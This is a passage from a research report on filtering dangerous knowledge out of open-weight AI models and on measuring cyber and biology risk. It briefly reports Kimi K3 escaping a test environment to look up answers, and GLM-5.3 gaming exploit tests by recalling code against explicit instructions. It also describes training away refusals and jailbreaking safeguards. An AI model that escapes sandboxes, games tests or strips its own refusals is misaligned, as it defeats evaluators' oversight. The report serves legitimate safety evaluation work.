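The filter caused no significant loss in science, code or prose. The mathematics results were too noisy to conclude much from. Anthropic's models started less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment is a weak test of what filtering would do to a knowledgeable model. Chen and colleagues left retraining the filtered models to future work.

In their comparison of six ways to identify harmful documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on test documents. It was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered text were slightly better at the dangerous questions than models trained without any filter. The test documents were synthetic and probably differ from real web pages. A developer therefore cannot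 tell from a classifier's test score how well it will keep knowledge out of a model.

OpenAI reported a negative result in its study of gpt-oss, also in August 2025. The company had reused filters for weapons-related text from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores in general science and mathematics. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology because OpenAI had not made the same cut in its training text. But after they trained away both models' refusals, the two did about equally well. OpenAI concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" and added that an attacker might not gain much from further pretraining on biology either.

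Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, cite this result as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it. That seems the best reading. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, since a fact that appeared in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty. The two models also differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the text. But OpenAI's tests covered skills that WMDP does not measure, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and gpt-oss is a far more capable model, so the result may show that good reasoning can make up for some missing text.

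Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI did not publish how much text its filters removed or how accurate they were. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She attributed the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims.

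### Larger models and finer filters

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering worked better as models grew. The experiments used models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Models of this size know too little about weapons for a direct test, so the researchers instead tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology.

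They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. A harmless document may contain a few sentences on a forbidden subject, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford's classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. One version of the method leaves those tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker.

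To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If the filtered model used *C* and an unfiltered one would need only *C*′, the slowdown is

*C* / *C*′.

For the largest models, removing documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and replacing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. The token-filtered model was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it scored close to chance on two medical exams. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

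The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to learning from general text with the medical content removed, but an attacker would fine-tune directly on medical text. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as resistant to this attack as a leading unlearning method. Their filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did, which counters the concern that a model has to understand a subject to recognise and decline questions about it.

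Developers may be able to add to this resistance during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. When fine-tuned on medical papers, their models, which had a billion weights, needed more than 20 times as many tokens to match an unfiltered model as models trained only on filtered text did. The paper dates from November 2026 and covers medicine in fairly small models, so it is too early to say whether the method would work for weapons-related knowledge in large ones.

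Researchers have also tested filtering on models of biological sequences, which learn from proteins or DNA much as language models learn from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving viruses, and that the loss was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the ability, though this took more computing power in larger models.

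### The cost to biology

The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* provide little evidence of how much less useful filtering would make a model to a working virologist. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions from MMLU, but left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the check therefore does not cover the fields where useful and dangerous knowledge are most closely related. A filter that discards documents mentioning inactivated vaccines will probably make a model less helpful to people who develop vaccines.

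Finer filters reduce this side effect. For the same loss of medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford's token filter did less damage to related knowledge of biology than their document filter, and their largest models showed no noticeable drop on MMLU's biology questions. Chen and colleagues found that when they made their filter too aggressive, performance fell first in chemistry and biology.

More precise filtering may give less durable protection, though. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. Staff at Anthropic have since said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and that removing enough would probably have taken out a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic decided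 against relying on filtering for these weapons and instead uses separate classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers, an alternative that developers of open-weight models do not have.

A broader filter does not always add much protection. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter removed three more fields than the narrow one but made biology only slightly slower to relearn.

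The open-book result makes the drawbacks of filtering for scientists easier to accept. A virologist can give a filtered model the papers she is working on and get nearly the same answers as from an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also connect a closed model to a database of sensitive literature only for users it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who supplies the papers.

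### Can a model work out what it never read?

Critics object that a capable model could rebuild the missing knowledge from general science. People invented every existing weapon without instructions, and a filtered model still has much of the physics, chemistry and biology they started from. If it also reasons well, a user could describe what a device or substance should do, without naming it, and ask the model to design it. The developer could prevent this only by removing the general science or weakening the reasoning, and either would ruin the model for ordinary work. On this view, filtering works on today's small research models because they aren't capable enough to rebuild what was removed.

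One reply is that much practical knowledge cannot be deduced. Understanding how cells work is not enough to know which strain, temperature or concentration succeeded in a particular experiment, because somebody had to try it and write down the result. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about precise facts found in relatively few documents. Their scores also fit this reply, since models that kept their school and college biology could not work out the answers to WMDP questions. But those models had little ability to reason, and the questions mostly test factual knowledge. A stronger model might do without some of the facts, or propose experiments that would supply them.

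Filtering can also be worthwhile if a model can reconstruct the missing information, but only unreliably. A novice who gets ten plausible procedures from a model, nine of them wrong, may be unable to tell which one works. An expert could, but also needs less help. This argument weakens as models make fewer mistakes and learn to check their own work.

The experiments on scale do not settle whether the objection is right. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. However, their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and the objection concerns models that can carry out long chains of reasoning. The gpt-oss result matches the objection's prediction, but a filter that left half the biology in the training data would produce the same result.

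Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model whose developers filtered its training data, provides more direct evidence. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers trained a simple statistical model on 37 examples to predict the virulence of influenza viruses from Evo 2's internal signals. It did 77% better than the same method applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers infer that Evo 2 had acquired relevant knowledge despite the filter, presumably from the sequences that remained. A language model is an easy baseline for a DNA model to beat, and predicting virulence is a much more limited ability than designing a virus. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn something about a subject from data its developers considered safe.

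The disagreement is therefore about how much of a dangerous capability consists of recorded results and how much follows from general principles. The answer probably differs between fields. Filtering should work better where success depends on many experimental details. It should work less well in computer security, where a model that understands software can look for weaknesses by reading code and test its ideas immediately. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved, and whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as attack and defence in computer security.

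Most attackers would not need the model to reconstruct the missing facts anyway. If the facts are in published papers, it is easier to give the model a search tool. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues played down this danger, arguing that a person with a search tool could find the same papers without the model's help.

In November 2026, O'Brien withdrew that argument. He wrote that he had focused too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, and that an agent can help a lot even with things its user already knows how to do. He can write code himself, for example, but agents that run his experiments around the clock still make him far more productive. By the same reasoning, an attacker who could find and understand the papers without help might still get much further with a model that reads them and plans the work.

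O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He worried that his paper had painted "a too rosy picture", and said it should have done more to show how filtering fails. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models improve. He thinks a lasting solution would have to survive tampering and keep a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when given the relevant text. He does not think developers can achieve this by scaling up known techniques. He also feared that companies would treat filtering as a complete answer, and mentioned Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible case. But he did not advise them to stop filtering, and complained that developers of open-weight models had barely begun to invest even in this, the simplest available measure.

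## What have developers of open models removed, and for what reasons?

Only a few developers of open-weight models have said that they removed a dangerous capability, and each removed a single kind: Stability AI targeted sexual images, OpenAI weapons-related knowledge, and Moonshot hacking. Stability AI and Moonshot came close to saying that they did this because anyone can strip out a refusal. OpenAI, however, reused a filter it had built for a closed model. Z.ai warned publicly about the hacking capabilities of its GLM-5.3 but has not reported removing anything.

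### Sexual images in Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion, from the British company Stability AI, produces images from written descriptions. When the company published the first version in August 2022, the main safeguard was a separate program that checked each finished image and blacked out sexual ones. The program came with the download, and users could switch it off by changing a few lines of code.

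For version 2.0, released that November, Stability AI filtered the training images instead. LAION, the non-profit that had assembled the image collection, also supplied a classifier that estimated how likely an image was to be unsafe. According to the model card, Stability AI discarded every image that scored above 0.1. Emad Mostaque, then the chief executive, told users in a chat reported by The Verge that an open model that can draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, so the developer has to remove one of the two. A checker does not solve that problem, because users can switch it off. This is the clearest case of a developer removing a capability because users could remove the safeguard.

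Many users were angry. They called the model censored, argued that each user should decide what to generate, and found that it drew people badly. Some of the anger was about a different change, a new text-reading component that made the model worse at imitating named artists. When Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks later, it conceded that version 2.0 drew people badly because the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data. The company trained the model for another 155,000 steps on images that scored up to 0.98, after well over a million steps for version 2.0. Loosening the filter therefore took much less training than making the original model, although Stability AI already had the hardware and the missing images.

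People who wanted sexual images could still make them with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had come out only a month before the filtered release and which many users kept. Stability AI continued to filter anyway. When Stable Diffusion 3 produced badly deformed bodies in June 2024, users again blamed the missing adult images, though nobody outside the company could confirm this.

### OpenAI's inherited filter

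In its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or withdraw it. This is the premise of the argument for removing capabilities. But OpenAI had built the weapons filter for GPT-4o, a closed model, so open weights cannot have been the original reason for it. Anthropic, which has also run filtering experiments, does not publish its weights either.

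The decision to publish weights had a clearer effect on testing, since OpenAI based the release on the result of its malicious fine-tuning test. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to refuse, as it does its closed models. It used the filter to try to limit what the model learned, but did not rely on the filter having worked. Since the filter made no visible difference when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, it is doubtful whether gpt-oss counts as a case of capability removal.

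### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but said it would wait two weeks to release the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this skill developed faster than the company had expected.

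The table gives Z.ai's own results for the model and its predecessor. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains, CyberGym requires only an input that triggers a known flaw, while ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from a first crash towards full control of V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its time limits vary with each model's speed.

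| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks (3.3%) | 105 tasks (12.1%) |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks (4.5%) | 130 tasks (15.0%) |

Z.ai calls the new skill "emergent", which overstates how accidental it was. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew well beyond what the company had aimed for, which would explain both accounts.

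Z.ai could have repeated the post-training without the security tasks. It has not reported doing so, and two weeks would have been a short time for it. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the last, a form of refusal training, is part of the download. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

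The weights appeared on August 25, three days early, under a licence with one unusual condition. According to noze, companies with revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. The condition may influence how a large cloud provider runs the model, but it will not deter criminals.

Z.ai also had a reason to keep the skill, since defenders need it. The company said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or serious. That overstates what the models did alone, because noze found that outside partners had submitted the findings, with one security company accounting for 56% of them. Hugging Face provides a better example. Its staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails had stopped leading American models from helping. A model that didn't understand attacks would have been little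 use in that investigation.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. The refusal training also seems to have been a change for the company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the tasks the safety organisation SaferAI set it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

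### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two months later, Moonshot did remove security data from a model's training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. During that work, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It took both out of the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

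Moonshot has not reported any change to the pretraining text. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it presumably retains whatever K3 learned about security from that text. NVIDIA notes on its page for Kimi K3 that the model's card does not disclose the pretraining datasets, so outsiders cannot tell how much K3 learned.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, which is widely used to run web services. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. The program's usual defences against exploits are switched on. To pass, the model must achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any commands the attacker chooses. It has three attempts per task.

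A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The share of the improvement that removal gave back is therefore

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%,

or about a sixth. The failure rate, meanwhile, doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Doubling sounds like more, but it matters little to an attacker who can choose among several flaws. If success on one flaw does not depend on success on another, the chance of exploiting at least one of two is 1 − 0.095² = 99.1% for the first version and 1 − 0.19² = 96.4% for the second.

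Even the 9.5-point drop may be partly luck. Constantin also gives Moonshot's figure of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, namely 19, 17, 7 and 18. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but the match suggests that the test had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer after the removal. If all tasks were equally hard, two equally good models would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. The improvement over Kimi K3 is ten tasks, which is far too large to be chance.

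Moonshot's test is probably also easier than some others. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when British and American government institutes examined Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The same model solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore does not mean that it could break into four out of five real systems.

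TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on November 5 that the weights were available. No outside group appears to have published a test of the model's hacking ability in the month since. Outsiders could test the published version, but they could not repeat Moonshot's comparison because they lack both the tasks and the version that still had the security material.

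Moonshot's reason was that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a standard of marginal risk, and it loosens as the best closed models improve, because the next Kimi may then improve as much without breaking the rule. Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, such as people who check old software that nobody else reviews, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

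Other pressures may have played a part. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to find flaws. In August, Kimi K3 had drawn criticism after it escaped from a test environment and looked up the answers online. AsiaOne and Constantin report these events but don't say that they caused the removal. Moonshot's stated reason depends on the model being open, whereas OpenAI's filter did not.

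### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks how long the name is. A longer name will overwrite whatever is stored next to it. To fix this, a programmer has to read the code, notice the missing check, and try a long name to see what breaks. An attacker follows the same steps before working out which overlong name would let them take control of the program. A model developer cannot remove a model's ability to do these shared steps without making it worse at finding and fixing bugs, which is much of what customers pay for.

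Biology depends more than hacking does on recorded results, which a filter can find. Testing a biological procedure also requires a laboratory, whereas a computer can run an attempted exploit and show within seconds whether it worked. Reinforcement learning depends on such automatic feedback, so a model can attempt exploits millions of times and discover methods that its training data doesn't describe.

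GLM-5.3 suggests that the ability to solve ExploitGym tasks may depend little on pretraining documents. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze quotes Z.ai as saying that "scaling post-training is all we did". The number of tasks solved in two hours still rose from 29 to 105. A stricter filter on the pretraining text might have lowered the starting point, but it would not have affected the post-training that produced the improvement. The weights of GLM-5.2 have been public since June, so a well-funded group could give that model similar training.

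This does not prove that hacking skill comes from ordinary programming, because Z.ai included security tasks in the training. Moonshot's comparison is better evidence, since the model still made five sixths of the improvement after the company removed the security material from both later phases. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the skill came with broad programming data. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the security tasks Moonshot found in its own reinforcement learning. The second seems right, unless Moonshot missed much of the security material. It could have, because a report of a security flaw can look like any other bug report, and the company has not described how it decided what counted as security.

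Li and colleagues' success in unlearning computer-security knowledge is consistent with this. A model can answer WMDP's questions from memory, and a capable programming model that failed them could still find where a program breaks by reading its code.

Some parts of hacking do resemble biology. Defeating a particular defence often takes a trick that somebody discovered and wrote down, and a filter could remove such descriptions. After Z.ai used training that rewarded security work, the largest relative gains were in building exploits, so a developer that leaves out this training may remove some of the most dangerous skill with little loss of ordinary programming ability. Moonshot's model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. The removal evidently did not ruin the model's programming ability, but Moonshot would have to publish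 scores for versions with and without the removal to show how much was lost.

### What other developers disclose

The other large developers of open-weight models have described their filtering in less detail and have mostly given other reasons for it. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta said it had avoided further filtering so that people could use the model for work such as recognising hate speech. For Llama 3, in 2024, it excluded websites with adult content, large amounts of personal information, or material that broke its safety standards. Google's 2025 documents for Gemma 3 mention filters for child abuse material, personal information and content that violates its policies. Google also tested the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and judged it to be low, but did not attribute this to a filter.

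Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text for Qwen3 by subject, educational value and safety, but it did not specify what it had left out as unsafe. DeepSeek wrote in 2024 that it had removed contentious material from the data for its V2 model to reduce regional cultural bias. Neither document describes removing text on biology or computer security to keep that knowledge out of a model that anyone can alter. Companies may filter more than they disclose, and newer models may differ, but these models have no published figures comparable to Moonshot's 90.5% and 81.0%.

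So far, a few developers have added removal to their safeguards, but it has not replaced refusals. OpenAI used both. Z.ai strengthened its refusals in August 2026, years after researchers had shown how cheaply people can remove them. Moonshot had hardly relied on refusals to prevent hacking, since NIST, the American standards institute, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the July tests. Refusals are still useful when a company runs a model on its own servers, and none of these developers has suggested giving them up.

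What developers say has changed more than what they do. In 2022 Stability AI loosened its filter within weeks of the complaints. By late 2026 two Chinese companies had publicly treated their models' hacking ability as a reason to change a release, and one of them had published a measurement of what removal achieved. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia in November also advises developers to start protecting open-weight models during pretraining, but Z.ai has not reported doing this for any of its own models.

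## How is danger measured once refusals no longer count?

Testers who set refusals aside can judge how dangerous a model could be in four main ways: asking it questions, giving it practical tasks, retraining it for harm and testing it again, or measuring whether it helps people do real laboratory work. These methods can give very different impressions of the danger. Models that outscored experts on some biology questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Any of these tests can show that a model is able to do something, but a poor result does not prove that a later user couldn't get more out of the same weights.

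### Questions about knowledge

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are quick to run and give a model no opportunity to refuse. Questions that need a written answer can probe deeper, but a model can refuse them. Gryphon Free Response, for example, asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss scored about 0% as released because it always refused, so the score didn't measure what the model knew. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20%.

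Whether a model beats experts also depends on the skill tested. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test of this skill, OpenAI asked biologists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used that nobody could find online. The biologists then described what happens when someone performs a step wrongly, and the model had to identify the error. A model cannot pass this test by remembering a published paper, so the test comes closer to measuring practical competence than WMDP does.

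Published questions also stop being a fair test of a model once it has been trained on them. OpenAI trained its altered model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, and anyone else who fine-tunes a model can do the same, deliberately or not.

### Practical tasks

In a practical test, the model works as an agent. It receives a goal and tools, runs commands, reads the results, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. Hacking suits this kind of test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Some tasks are narrow, such as turning one known flaw into an exploit. Others take place on a cyber range, a simulated network where the model has to carry out a whole attack.

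*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used both narrow tasks and a range. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The narrow tasks were the 41 in ExploitBench. The range, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the assessment's results with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

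| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the range | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing a single exploit because ExploitBench gives credit for earlier stages, such as crashing the program or gaining the power to read and write its memory. Zero successes in 41 tasks is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model succeeds on each task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails on all 41 is

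(1 − *p*)⁴¹,

which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 7%. The result rules out a model that often achieves full control of V8, but not one that does so occasionally.

On the range, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it a way in. They also noted that their network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a path to the goal existed.

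The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. They did not need to do anything similar for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network.

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from one of Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain the gap, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the answers would include little of that skill. This explanation is conjecture, but the gap shows that testers cannot infer hacking ability from general scores.

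### GLM-5.3 and the choice of test

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer to the leading closed models a few weeks later. CAISI assessed it on September 17 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29. In the exploit tests reported that month, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April because of its skill at building exploits. The difference of six is too small to rank the two models. If all the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time.

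Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, and simple techniques worked in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this contrast because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. CAISI, which sells no models, tested separately, and its ranking supports the finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. Irregular, a security company, found even less resistance than Anthropic did. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

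The bypass rate matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through somebody else's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models depends on the task. Axios reports that it scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, which does not require a working exploit. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and completed 130 ExploitGym tasks in six hours against 247. These are Z.ai's own figures. A developer that published only the CyberGym score would make it seem that open models had caught up, although building a working exploit is the more dangerous skill.

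Practical tests can also overstate ability. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Its researchers read the transcripts and found that the model had often reconstructed the original code from memory to compare it with the altered version. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, though in some of those the model had already found the flaw and used the code only as support. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is in the weights. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though the researchers had explicitly forbidden it.

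An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean copy to compare with, so a score obtained this way is weak evidence of the threat. Irregular's 13 scenarios are harder to pass from memory because they require a series of dependent steps through a simulated network. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. It built routes between machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded so far for an open-weight model.

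### How many months behind?

A score of 54% or step 17 means little without a comparison, so AISI finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counts the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports a gap of four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

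The lower end comes from 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts allowed per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper end comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The narrow tasks are also limited, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level, the level most relevant to serious attacks.

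AISI said its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. About four months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on the 410 exploit attempts. That fits the lower end of the range, but one comparison is not enough to show that the gap has settled there.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. When closed models improve suddenly, an open model only a few months behind may lack a skill altogether. In July, for example, Kimi K3 completed none of the exploits, while the leading American models completed about half.

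### Building the worst case

These practical tests measured models much as their developers had released them, but an attacker can also fine-tune a model. OpenAI simulated this in its August 2025 study of gpt-oss by applying malicious fine-tuning to the larger of its two open-weight models, once for biology and once for hacking.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do extensive further training on a finished one. OpenAI used the same training system that it used for its own reasoning models.

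It first removed the refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science, stayed about the same.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised scores on tests of dangerous biology in earlier work. The training data included public and internal biology datasets and one built to address a particular weakness. OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model, inserted errors into procedures from the internet, and gpt-oss learned to find them.

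For hacking, the model practised on 264 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It had a command line, standard attack tools and a browser, but OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions.

The training worked much better in biology. The altered model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, which experts rarely write down, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

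In hacking, the altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the improvement was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither it nor o3 ever succeeded on the five simulated networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. The browser helped with progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

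### From the measurements to the release

OpenAI classifies a model as High risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the altered models and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

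OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see what the release would add to models that people could already download. On most biology tests, one of these models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The altered version of gpt-oss generally scored highest, but often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek's model with browsing by about three to five points. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public without advancing them significantly. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

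The comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement of o3, which also rested on tests. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so that comparison probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. This does not undermine the conclusion about marginal risk, but it means OpenAI did not measure how dangerous the existing models could already be made.

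Many developers, one after another, can also meet the standard of adding only a little risk. OpenAI warned that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a high level of danger without any single one standing out. It therefore recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

### Novices in a laboratory

OpenAI defines High risk by what a novice could do with a model, but the company tested only the models themselves. The most direct way to measure this risk is to give a model to some novices but not others and compare what they accomplish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind.

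The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

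The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

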